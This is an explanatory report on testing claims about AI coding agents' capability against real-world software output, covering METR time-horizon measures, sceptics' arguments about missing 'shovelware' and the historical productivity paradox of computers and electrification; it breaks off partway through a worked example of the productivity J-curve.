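# Testing claims about AI capability against what AI agents produce in the real world

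## What the test is: claims, output and the steps between them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and revises code over many steps to reach a goal that someone has set in ordinary language. AI companies and several independent evaluators say that the best agents can complete, without help, work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. This is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do. Agents cost little compared with programmers, and one person can run many of them at once. If the claim is true, the world should by now contain a lot of useful software made by agents, and people who doubt the claim ask where that software is.

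This report compares capability claims with field output, which is work that people produce with AI, or that AI produces by itself, outside tests. Released apps, merged code, mathematical proofs and sales all count. The comparison appeals to sceptics because it doesn't depend on anybody's benchmark. It is also easy to get wrong, because the claim "agents can do a day's work" has at least four meanings, and it takes many steps to turn a model's ability into a product that a stranger can find.

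### From autocomplete to agents

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete tools, which finished the line or block a programmer was typing. According to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, these tools saved keystrokes while the human did the engineering. Chat assistants came next, then tools that could edit many files. Anthropic released its agent Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI's Codex and an agent for GitHub's Copilot followed in May.

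*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a description of the task. If the model's reply requests a tool, such as opening a file or running tests, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record so far and sends the whole record back to the model. This repeats until the model's reply marks the task as complete. An agent building a feature might search the existing code, edit until the program compiles, then keep editing until the tests pass. Autocomplete has no such loop, so it gets no feedback on whether its suggestion worked.

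An interactive agent works alongside a developer in real time, and the developer approves or corrects its actions. An autonomous agent takes a task and completes it without supervision. The two are often the same product with a different setting, since the harness can either ask permission for each sensitive action or accept them all. Even so, a measurement of one is weak evidence about the other. A developer may gain from an interactive agent that is often wrong, because the developer catches the errors. An autonomous agent can be slow and still be useful, because ten of them can run overnight.

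Results in this field also go out of date within months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They do worse on tasks that require judgment because no automatic check is available. For example, when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

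### Four claims that sound alike

The narrowest claim is that a model succeeds on test tasks. Its usual measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks and 12 models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time t, the curve has the form

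p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve: it is h divided by 4^(1/β). With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two.

People often misread this number. It describes how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the human did. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, so a task rated at eight hours on METR's scale may take much less time for someone who knows the code. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour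 task. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks near its horizon of about two and a quarter hours, the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Very long horizons are even harder to interpret because most months-long human work involves collaboration, and METR (2026) noted in January that none of the tasks in its suite did.

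The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

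What AI agents produce in the real world has little direct bearing on whether models pass tests, since a model could pass every test without ever being deployed. The closest real-world equivalent to passing a test is probably a fix for a well-described bug that the project's maintainers merge without changes.

A different claim is that AI makes developers faster. The speed-up is the factor by which AI help multiplies the pace of work, so 2x means twice as fast, and it could be large even if no agent had ever built anything alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in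 eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. That figure compares two models, so it doesn't give the gain over working with no AI. The field output to look for is more finished work per developer, meaning more merged changes of the same quality or more releases (packaged, numbered versions of a program that its makers offer to users).

The phrase "a day's work alone" most naturally suggests a third ability, finishing a project without supervision. OpenAI has measured something close to this on tasks its own researchers delegated to agents. In October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, with nobody stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Both rates had risen sharply since March, though researchers had also changed what they chose to delegate. Fitting the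 curve above to those two rates, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes.

A fit to two points is crude, but others have found a similar gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models on both measures cuts the ratio to 33. Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anybody, which would make the internal figure too low. Even so, a ratio that large seems hard to explain away, and a benchmark horizon clearly can't substitute for a measure of unsupervised work.

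Projects are also harder than single tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of ten consecutive tasks completes all ten about 11% of the time, unless it notices and repairs its own failures. Field output that would show an agent can complete a project includes a working program that no human repaired, or a delegated change that went into use unmodified.

The last claim is that agents create something people value. Code can run and still fall well short of this. Gradient Institute distinguishes a prototype that appears to work from production software, which has to be secure and maintainable by people who didn't write it, and someone has to be accountable when it fails. The work also has to be useful to a particular employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met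 the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The relevant evidence from the field is whether people keep using what an agent made after the first week, or pay for it.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If a developer steers an agent closely and produces a very valuable program, its success would support the claims about speed and value but wouldn't test whether the agent can work unsupervised. Conversely, an agent might finish many projects alone that nobody wants, which would support the claim about unsupervised work but not the one about value.

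### The steps between ability and visible value

Even if the strongest claim is true of some model, a series of other things would have to happen before anyone could learn this from the state of the world.

| Step | What an observer could see | How it can fail although the earlier steps held |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do the work | Test results | The tests were easier than the work |
| Someone deploys it | Traces of agents in code repositories | An employer forbids it, or nobody thinks to try |
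| The agent writes the code | Saved changes and proposals to merge them | The request was vague, or the agent lacked access to a system it needed |
| A product is released | App-store listings, numbered versions | Security or legal review stops it |
| People use it | Downloads, active users | Nobody hears of it, or the old product is good enough |
| People pay | Sales, subscriptions | The maker gives it away |
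| Statistics record it | Revenue and productivity figures | One office built it for itself and never sold it |

Losses along such a chain multiply. If each of the six steps after the first goes right half the time, one project in 64 reaches the statistics. An observer would still expect about 16 from a thousand attempts. Finding none would be surprising if projects failed independently, but they may not. If they all have to pass through the same overloaded reviewers, a thousand attempts are not much more informative than one.

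Delays also add up. According to Gradient Institute, developers found only in November 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, that Claude Code could fairly reliably build production systems with partial supervision. A company that started a serious product that month and spent a year building, testing and selling it would have reached its first customers in late 2026. Deployment of agents, however, was quick. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, for the signatures and configuration files that agents leave behind. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026.

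In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) use a chain of this sort to ask whether organizations will build software for themselves instead of buying it. They state beforehand what would count against each link: no change beyond the earlier trend for creation, negligible installs for use, and unchanged shares of spending for purchasing. They also explain why purchasing might not change even if agents are excellent. The cost of building includes implementation, verification, migration from the old system, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. An agent might cut the implementation cost almost to zero without reducing the others. A sensible customer would then keep buying, and sales figures would not reflect the agent's ability.

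### What an absence can show

Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a belief. In its odds form,

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio far below 1 greatly reduces them.

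Not observing something is evidence against a claim only to the extent that you would expect to observe it if the claim were true. Suppose a neighbor is said to own a dog. You think this is 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then you hear no barking for a month. If there is no dog, silence is certain. If there is a dog behind a thin wall, the chance of hearing nothing for that long is perhaps one in twenty. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, so the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to about 17%. If the wall is thick concrete, the chance of not hearing a dog might be nine in ten, so the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls only to 78%. If the neighbor got the dog yesterday, one quiet night is very weak evidence even with a thin wall.

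Finding evidence can change a probability much more than failing to find it. Suppose you would hear a real dog through the concrete wall one month in ten, and might mistake some other noise for a bark one month in a hundred. A bark then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that there is a dog from 80% to about 98%, while a silent month barely changes it. Similarly, one well-documented product that an agent built alone could outweigh a long stretch in which nobody had found any, provided that someone had checked how much of the work people did.

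In software, some claims are more steps removed from the output than others. An empty app store would be poor evidence against the claim that agents succeed on benchmarks, but much better evidence against the claim that they routinely make things people want. Some people argue from the lack of shovelware, the large amounts of cheap, low-quality software that easy programming ought to produce. They have chosen a kind of output that needs few of the later steps, since a bad app is counted as a new release even if nobody pays for it or likes it.

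## The case that missing software counts against the claims

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, asked its readers what people had actually built with AI coding tools. The tools had been out for about two years, and some programmers said the tools made them five or ten times as fast. But the programs Ruthenis used weren't gaining features five times as quickly, and he hadn't come across five times as much software worth using.

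Ruthenis acknowledged that the gains might be limited to a few power users, since the tools were awkward for anything beyond routine code. But those users' projects ought to stand out, because someone who works ten times as fast can finish ten years' work in one. He searched for such projects with an AI research tool and accepted only one result, a reworking of old code in COBOL, a business language from the 1950s. He also looked at the AI companies themselves, where power users should be most common. Their chat products were little more than a text box with file uploads, and Anthropic had taken a long time to add a feature as small as displaying mathematical formulas.

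### What Ruthenis would accept as evidence

Ruthenis wanted the names of projects that wouldn't exist without language models. Failing that, he would take projects that had appeared too quickly for people to have written them unaided, or any corner of programming that was growing tenfold. He ruled out most of what people usually offer:

- stories of huge gains with no project attached
- economic indicators, because a bubble in AI investment could push them up
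- growth in the amount of code, because models can produce endless bloat
- layoffs and weak hiring of junior developers, which might only be the industry returning to its pre-pandemic trend
- toy programs, such as yet another copy of the game Snake
- "wrappers", meaning products whose main function is to give people access to a language model (he wanted ordinary software that AI had helped someone make faster or better)

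Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they make a strict test. In 2025, the people best at using AI were quite likely to be building AI products. One programmer who replied was running three projects at a time instead of one, and had shipped one tool and nearly finished another. Both were wrappers, so neither counted. Someone else posted a figure from the start-up investor Y Combinator, which said that language models had written 95% of the code at a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 batch. That figure doesn't show whether those companies built more than they otherwise would have.

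To explain why he had found so little, Ruthenis offered what he called a tentative conspiracy theory: language models mostly don't make programmers more productive on net. In his account, programmers save hours when a model writes the code, then lose about as many untangling it. Some projects grow quickly until the model can no longer handle them, and the programmer has to start again. The new programs are mostly trinkets that nobody uses, and much of the extra code in real products is bloat. People overlook this because getting working code moments after asking for it in plain English feels like magic, and they don't count the hours they later spend on it.

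Extra work is especially easy to miss when it falls on someone else. In the discussion that followed, one person described a colleague who swore they were many times as productive. Others in the office were trying to keep that colleague out of their workflows because they had to fix so many errors.

Ruthenis didn't fully believe his own theory. He estimated an overall productivity gain of 10–30%, plus time saved when a programmer starts work in an unfamiliar area. Many of the programmers who replied gave figures between 5% and 50%. One who had just moved to Claude Code, then only weeks old, reported going from 1.5x to more than 2x. Ruthenis expected the gain to stay roughly the same until AI companies solved "long-horizon agency", the ability to pursue a goal over a long period of work. Coding agents may have this ability, and if they do, his argument may no longer hold.

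### Judge's coin flips and charts

Mike Judge, a programmer with 25 years' experience, was a fan of AI coding until mid-2025. Then he read METR's trial, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Judge (2025) recalls in *Where's the Shovelware?* that he had told someone only the week before that AI was making him about 25% faster.

He decided to time himself. For each task, he estimated how long the coding would take by hand, then flipped a coin and used AI if it came up heads. Because he made the estimate before the flip, it couldn't depend on which method he was about to use. He recorded when he started and when he finished. After six weeks, his median result was 21% slower with AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and he worked out that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI was helping or hurting.

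Those figures allow a rough calculation of what the experiment could rule out. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so going from six weeks to about 23 would roughly halve it. If that is what it takes to make a 21% slowdown significant, then the slowdown Judge saw was about one standard error from zero (the usual threshold is about two). The 95% range for task time with AI then runs from about 17% less than by hand to about 76% more. That range includes a 1.2x speed-up but falls far short of a 2x speed-up, which would halve the time. Judge also said that with a gain that large, the study would already be over.

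Critics reasonably objected that a coin is a bad way to decide when to use AI, since much of the skill is knowing which jobs suit it. Suppose AI makes 30% of a programmer's work five times as fast and makes the rest take 30% longer. Using it for everything cuts total time by only 3%, which is too little to detect in six weeks of coin flips. Using it only where it helps cuts total time by 24%, a speed-up of about 1.3x. So Judge may have missed a real gain, though the gain in this example is smaller than a doubling.

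One programmer's diary couldn't support a claim about the whole industry, so Judge turned to public counts. He charted new releases in the app stores, new games on Steam (the main online shop for PC games), domain name registrations and new public projects on GitHub. The charts were "flat at best", though he suggested that readers would expect a steep climb after years of growing AI use. The charts didn't show when AI-assisted coding became common, and Judge concluded that nobody was shipping more than before.

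Judge complained that there weren't "10,000 Tetris clones on Steam", which is the kind of software Ruthenis refused to count. But a clone needs few of the steps that come after writing the code, so if AI had made code easy to write, clones should have appeared first.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, looked for AI's effect on productivity in studies of programmers. He wrote when the leading tools were still mostly autocomplete and chat, and influencers were promising that AI would make programmers ten times as productive. One study of 800 programmers had found little improvement and more bugs. Another had found a 26% gain for junior developers and only marginal gains for senior ones. Citing the baseball statistician Bill James from memory, Marcus wrote that if an elephant has walked through the snow, we ought to be able to see its tracks. The evidence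 he saw pointed to a modest improvement. He thought this was because a tenfold gain requires a deep understanding of the problem, which in his view generative AI lacks and faster typing can't replace.

Studies like these measure productivity directly, so Marcus's version of the argument doesn't depend on anyone publishing an app. But each result applies to particular tools and people. Marcus responded to METR's trial in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, taking it as a sign that people might be imagining their gains. He also passed on METR's caveat that the developers were experienced and worked on large codebases they had often helped build, and that AI would probably help more elsewhere.

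### The argument in five premises

In full, the argument from public counts runs like this:

1. By 2025, a large share of programmers had used AI tools for long enough to finish things with them.
2. The tools multiply the amount of software that those programmers finish, by two or by ten depending on who is making the claim.
3. Programmers release a fairly steady share of what they finish to the public.
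4. Public counts of new software are accurate enough that a doubling would be obvious.
5. The counts stayed flat.

These can't all be true. Judge kept the rest and rejected the multiplier.

Public counts are hard to game. A company can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, but it can't easily get thousands of strangers to release new games on Steam. Judge also named the numbers that should rise if he was wrong, a risk that sceptics often avoid. Anyone who accepted in 2025 that flat counts make it less likely that AI speeds up programmers also has to accept that a surge makes it more likely.

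### Large gains for a few people

Several of the people who answered Ruthenis thought that he and Judge were looking for a bigger effect than they should expect. Suppose that all programmers used to produce the same amount, and that a fraction *a* of them now work *s* times as fast. Total output then grows by a factor of

1 + a(s − 1)

If ten programmers in a company of 1,000 become ten times as productive, those ten produce 100 units of work and the other 990 still produce 990. Total output rises 9%, from 1,000 units to 1,090.

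| Share of programmers who gain | Their speed-up | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10x | 9% |
| 45% | 1.2x | 9% |
| 50% | 2x | 50% |
| 10% | 10x | 90% |

The total is the same whether a few programmers make enormous gains or nearly half of them make small ones. Neither would be visible in a count that normally moves by 10% from year to year.

The formula assumes that the people who gain were average to begin with. If they were the best programmers in the company and did a tenth of its work, the same 10x improvement would raise the total by 90%. One commenter thought this unlikely, because the most productive engineers are usually no longer held back by coding and spend their time on things that AI can't yet speed up.

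This reply weakens Judge's argument much more than that of Ruthenis, who had already allowed for a small group of power users. Even if the total hardly changes, somebody should be able to point to a few astonishing projects. One participant in the discussion made the same point about start-ups, which can organize themselves around AI from the beginning. This person hadn't heard of one that had shipped a five-year project in a year or beaten an established firm ten times its size.

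Other programmers doubted that Ruthenis would notice even a general speed-up. A fivefold gain lasting one year would produce five years of progress in that year, but one of them remarked that software in 2022 didn't feel very different from software in 2017. Gains also spread slowly, and a threefold improvement that takes five years to reach everybody comes to about 25% a year. These are good reasons to distrust a personal impression, but they don't rebut Judge's charts. If programmers released five years' worth of apps in twelve months, monthly releases would rise fivefold even if none of the apps felt new.

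### Where the data stopped

In *I've got your shovelware right here*, published five days after Judge's essay, the programmer Justin Searls (2025) pointed out that much of the data ended around March or April 2025, which he thought was exactly when AI coding tools became worth using. Claude Code was at most about two months old by then, and people would have needed some of that time to build and publish anything. Searls also thought that only early adopters were using agents even by September. He had talked to a manager whose team had an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models, and none of the developers had used the account in August.

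Judge's charts are therefore good evidence against the promises people made in 2023 and 2024, but very little evidence about the coding agents that were replacing autocomplete as he wrote. Someone in early 2023 might have given even odds to the claim that autocomplete and chat would soon double the output of half of all programmers, which would have raised the totals by 50%. The probability of seeing flat charts two years later might be 10% if that claim were true and 90% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9, and the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 10%. For a claim about coding agents, flat charts up to April 2025 are nearly as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the ratio is close to 1 and the charts barely change the claim's probability.

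A reader who wanted to write a follow-up found another weakness in the app-store charts, which were stock images from the data vendor Statista. The one for Google's store peaked at 140,000 new apps a month, far above the other figures the reader could find. Data from another provider, Appfigures, showed releases rising by about 75% on both stores from about March 2025 onwards, from around 20,000 to 35,000 on Google's and from 17,000 to 30,000 on Apple's. So app releases on both stores had probably started to rise at about the point where Judge's charts ended. The GitHub figures held up when checked and showed no rise.

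People were still making the argument in 2026. In *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) looked for a doubling of software output, which they considered a conservative figure, in PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. They found no obvious change in the total after ChatGPT's release. Others had begun to change their minds. Jerod Santo had found Judge's question compelling but not quite convincing when it came out. By February 2026, in *The shovelware cometh*, he expected a flood of new software, because monthly "Show HN" posts, where people present their projects on the forum Hacker News, had more than doubled in a year. He thought it had taken this long because the tools had needed to improve and because programmers are bad at finishing and releasing what they start. Tilley, in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, later reported an 84% increase in new apps on Apple's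 App Store in one quarter.

### Average gains and best cases

Judge's charts are about the average programmer. People often cite them against claims about what an agent can do at its best, but flat totals are weak evidence on that question. Judge's conclusion that nobody was shipping more also goes too far, since some people can ship far more while the total barely moves. His practical advice holds up better, because the average is what matters to the developers he was writing for, whose managers were pressing them to adopt AI and who worried that everyone else was getting ahead.

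Searls argued that the two questions are unrelated. In his view, one developer finishing one project sooner than would otherwise have been possible is enough to show what the tools can do. His own example was a piece of shovelware that he finished in about two days, with roughly three hours of his attention. He thought it would have taken weeks by hand and that he wouldn't have bothered.

"Weeks" is a programmer's own estimate, and METR's trial showed that such estimates can be unreliable. But the gap between weeks and three hours is much bigger than the errors in that trial. If "weeks" means two weeks of full-time work, Searls saved about 77 of 80 hours. Even if he overestimated the job fivefold, three hours would still be about a fifth of the time it needed. This is decent evidence that agents could produce small programs very quickly by September 2025. It doesn't show how much agents sped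 up the rest of Searls's work, let alone anyone else's.

In *AI and Software Productivity*, the economist Arnold Kling thought that Judge was too good a programmer to benefit from AI. He guessed that Judge was in the 98th percentile of programmers and that Claude might be in the 40th, which would make it too weak to help Judge but could still help Kling a lot, since he had last written code in Notepad. He used Claude to build a website in a couple of weeks, and believes it would have taken him years without it. He never edited the code himself because he was afraid of making it worse.

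If Kling is right about who gains, though, the missing shovelware is harder to explain. There are far more people like him than like Judge, and a tool that turns them into programmers should lead to a lot of amateur apps. Kling answered that the world doesn't particularly need more apps, and that AI's success will depend on whether it improves education and health care. He may be right about what AI is worth, but people make video games whether or not the world needs more of them.

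### Why isn't everyone getting rich?

A blogger who signs as marco put a blunter version of the argument in a title, *Why aren't you using AI to get rich?* A programmer who really worked ten times as fast could complete ten fixed-price contracts in the time a rival needs for one. This version doesn't need public releases or good statistics, because the programmer would earn the money even if the work stayed private.

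The money argument works only if the advantage is scarce, and anyone can buy these tools for between $20 and a few hundred dollars a month. Suppose a job pays $10,000 and takes ten weeks. If only one programmer can do it in a week, that programmer gets rich. If every bidder can do it in a week, they undercut one another until the price is nearer $1,000, and they all earn about what they did before while their customers keep the difference. The argument therefore works well against people who claim a tenfold advantage over their competitors, but badly against the claim that the tools help everybody.

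Some sceptics applied the same reasoning to hiring. They argued that if each programmer now produced ten times as much for the same salary, companies should be trying to hire every programmer they could find, yet executives were citing AI as a reason to hire fewer. This argument holds only for a company that still has plenty of profitable software to write. A company with a fixed amount of work would finish it with fewer people.

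Writing code ten times faster helps little if most of your job is something else. marco passed on a story from a programmer whose manager had declared that AI should turn ten days of work into one. The manager had also asked for a new version of a security library on a very old operating system. It took four hours of meetings to establish that the team needed to update a different piece of software.

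## The case that output lags or escapes measurement: the productivity paradox

The missing software has a precedent. By the late 1980s, American companies had been buying computers for years, yet productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, was growing more slowly than before. Economists call it a productivity paradox when a powerful technology is widely used but doesn't show up in the productivity statistics. Two of the several explanations they proposed might also fit coding agents. The extra output may arrive late, or it may already exist where nobody counts it.

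### Solow's complaint

The best-known statement of the paradox comes from *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a book review by the MIT economist Robert Solow. He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. Solow allowed that this might be true. But Cohen and Zysman also wrote that they didn't need to show a break in productivity growth, because any break would depend on how effectively companies used the technology.

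Solow called this a cop-out. He wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Everyone felt that they had lived through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan.

In the review, that line is an objection to the excuse that American companies were using computers badly, though people usually quote it as a puzzle about computers. People now make the same excuse for AI. If bad use had been the only problem, productivity should have sped up in countries whose companies used computers well, such as Japan.

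### Four explanations for the computer paradox

A few years later Erik Brynjolfsson, also at MIT, reviewed the research on computers and productivity in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993). He reported that computing power in the US economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970. Between the mid-1970s and 1986, output per production worker rose by 16.9%, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%, even though information workers had most of the computers.

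Brynjolfsson then estimated how large an effect to expect. The country's stock of information technology was worth about 10% of a year's national output, so a 20% return on it would raise output by 2%. Companies had taken about 30 years to build up that stock, so it would have added only about 0.06 percentage points to growth each year. With any return between −20% and +40%, the effect on growth would have been no more than about 0.1 points a year. Nobody could find an effect that small in figures that oil prices and recessions also move. Brynjolfsson therefore argued that the lack of evidence for productivity gains did not necessarily mean there were none.

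That calculation explains the national figures, but studies of individual businesses had disappointing results too. One study of 60 manufacturing business units found that information technology had contributed roughly nothing to output over five years. Another, covering all of US manufacturing, estimated that an extra dollar spent on information technology returned about 80 cents. A study of 138 medical supply wholesalers found that heavy computer users tended to perform either very well or very badly. Some researchers took this to mean that computers help well-organized companies and add to the confusion in badly organized ones.

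Brynjolfsson sorted the possible explanations into four groups:

- **Mismeasurement.** Managers bought computers to improve quality, variety and speed of service, which statistics capture badly. A clothing company that adds colors and sizes can look less productive than one that makes a single shirt. Cash machines can lower a bank's measured productivity because customers write fewer checks.
- **Lags.** People need time to learn a new technology and reorganize around it. One study that Brynjolfsson worked on found that the strongest effects on how companies were organized came after two to three years.
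- **Redistribution.** A company may use computers for market research that wins customers from a rival. The company gains, but the economy as a whole doesn't.
- **Mismanagement.** Managers have trouble measuring the benefits too, so they may buy systems that aren't worth the money, or keep habits that no longer make sense. "Get all the available information before deciding" was good advice in 1960 and a recipe for overload once information was cheap.

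These explanations make different predictions, which helps in testing them.

| Explanation | What happens to companies that invest heavily | What happens to measured national productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Their customers benefit in ways the accounts miss | Little, unless the statistics improve |
| Lags | They do worse at first and better later | It rises after a delay |
| Redistribution | They gain at the expense of their rivals | Little |
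| Mismanagement | On average they gain nothing | Little, unless management improves |

Brynjolfsson thought measurement problems might account for most of the gap. When nobody can measure an improvement, people assume by default that there was none. He doubted it was a coincidence that the paradox looked worst in services and office work, where measurement was poorest. Programming has the same problem, since there is no good unit for how much software a person has produced.

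### Why factories had to be rebuilt

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David gave the lag explanation its most influential example, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that electric motors still supplied well under half a percent of the mechanical power in manufacturing at the end of that decade. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it didn't pass 50% until around 1920. Devine (1983) calculated that it was about 78% by 1929.

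Productivity growth took just as long to pick up. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labor that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, the gap was more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried power to the machines. Factories often had several floors so that the shafts could be shorter, and their walls had to be strong enough to hold everything up. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used each one to turn a section of the shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but kept the belts, the shafts and the awkward layout.

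The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and a manager could close one department for changes without stopping the rest. But getting these gains usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Power from utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914 to 1917.

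Electricity explains only part of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a reason to reorganize and to hire more carefully. An unsigned online summary of the 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, puts the acceleration at about five percentage points and links roughly half of it to the motors that drove individual machines.

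Part of the delay is simple arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 30%, and let D be the share of production that uses it. Average cost is then 1 − 0.3D, as a fraction of the old cost. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, productivity growth at any moment is proportional to

D(1 − D) / (1 − 0.3D)

The contribution to productivity growth is about six times as large at 50% adoption as at 5%, and it peaks at about 54%. David pointed out that, in general, a cost-saving technology contributes most to productivity growth after more than half of its potential users have adopted it. Adoption of coding agents was still well below that level in the GitHub projects that Robbes and colleagues examined, and even their estimate only counts projects where someone had started using an agent. A company that gives its programmers agents but plans, reviews and releases software exactly as before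 is closer to a factory that adopted group drive, in which an electric motor powered a group of machines through the old system of shafts and belts.

This history was a good reason in 1990 not to give up on computers yet, but, as David recognized, it didn't show that a productivity surge had to come, or when. He warned that such a transition isn't guaranteed to succeed and that companies can waste a lot of money on dead ends along the way.

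### Growth rose after 1995 and fell again after 2004

Productivity growth did pick up. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, divided the postwar years into four periods:

| Period | Average growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Syverson cites research that attributes the faster productivity growth between 1995 and 2004 to producing and using information technology. A 1987 prediction that computers would never raise productivity would therefore have been wrong, and a delay of about 25 years from the first microprocessors fits David's account reasonably well. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, describes the view that the paradox is "long since resolved."

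But the surge lasted only ten years. *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that productivity in the business sector grew by just over half a percent a year between 2010 and 2015. Even at its best, the computer age only matched the productivity growth of 1947 to 1973, when most offices had no computers. This history gives sceptics about AI a reason for patience, but it also shows that a technology can reach every desk and still leave productivity growth no higher than it was before.

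### The productivity J-curve

Besides delaying the gains, a lag can make measured productivity fall while companies prepare for them. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) for general purpose technologies, which spread through the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. They think AI is probably one of these.

Their starting point is the standard equation of growth accounting:

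g_Y = (rK/Y) × g_K + (wN/Y) × g_N + g_A

Here g means a growth rate, Y is the value of output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and N is labor. The prices of capital and labor are r and w, so rK/Y and wN/Y are the shares of output paid to each. The last term, g_A, is growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after accounting for growth in capital and labor. Statisticians can't observe g_A directly, so they calculate it by subtraction, and any error in the other terms also causes an error in g_A.

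New technologies cause two such mistakes. Suppose a company takes people off their normal work to learn a new system and redesign procedures around it. Their hours count as labor, but what they build is an intangible asset that statistics usually don't count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the new procedures help the company produce more, but because nobody counted them as capital, measured productivity rises too much.

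For example, a company might have 100 workers who each normally make one unit of goods a year. Ten of them stop making goods for two years to redesign the company's procedures, and from the third year the new procedures add five units a year.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning procedures | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Correct productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
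| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
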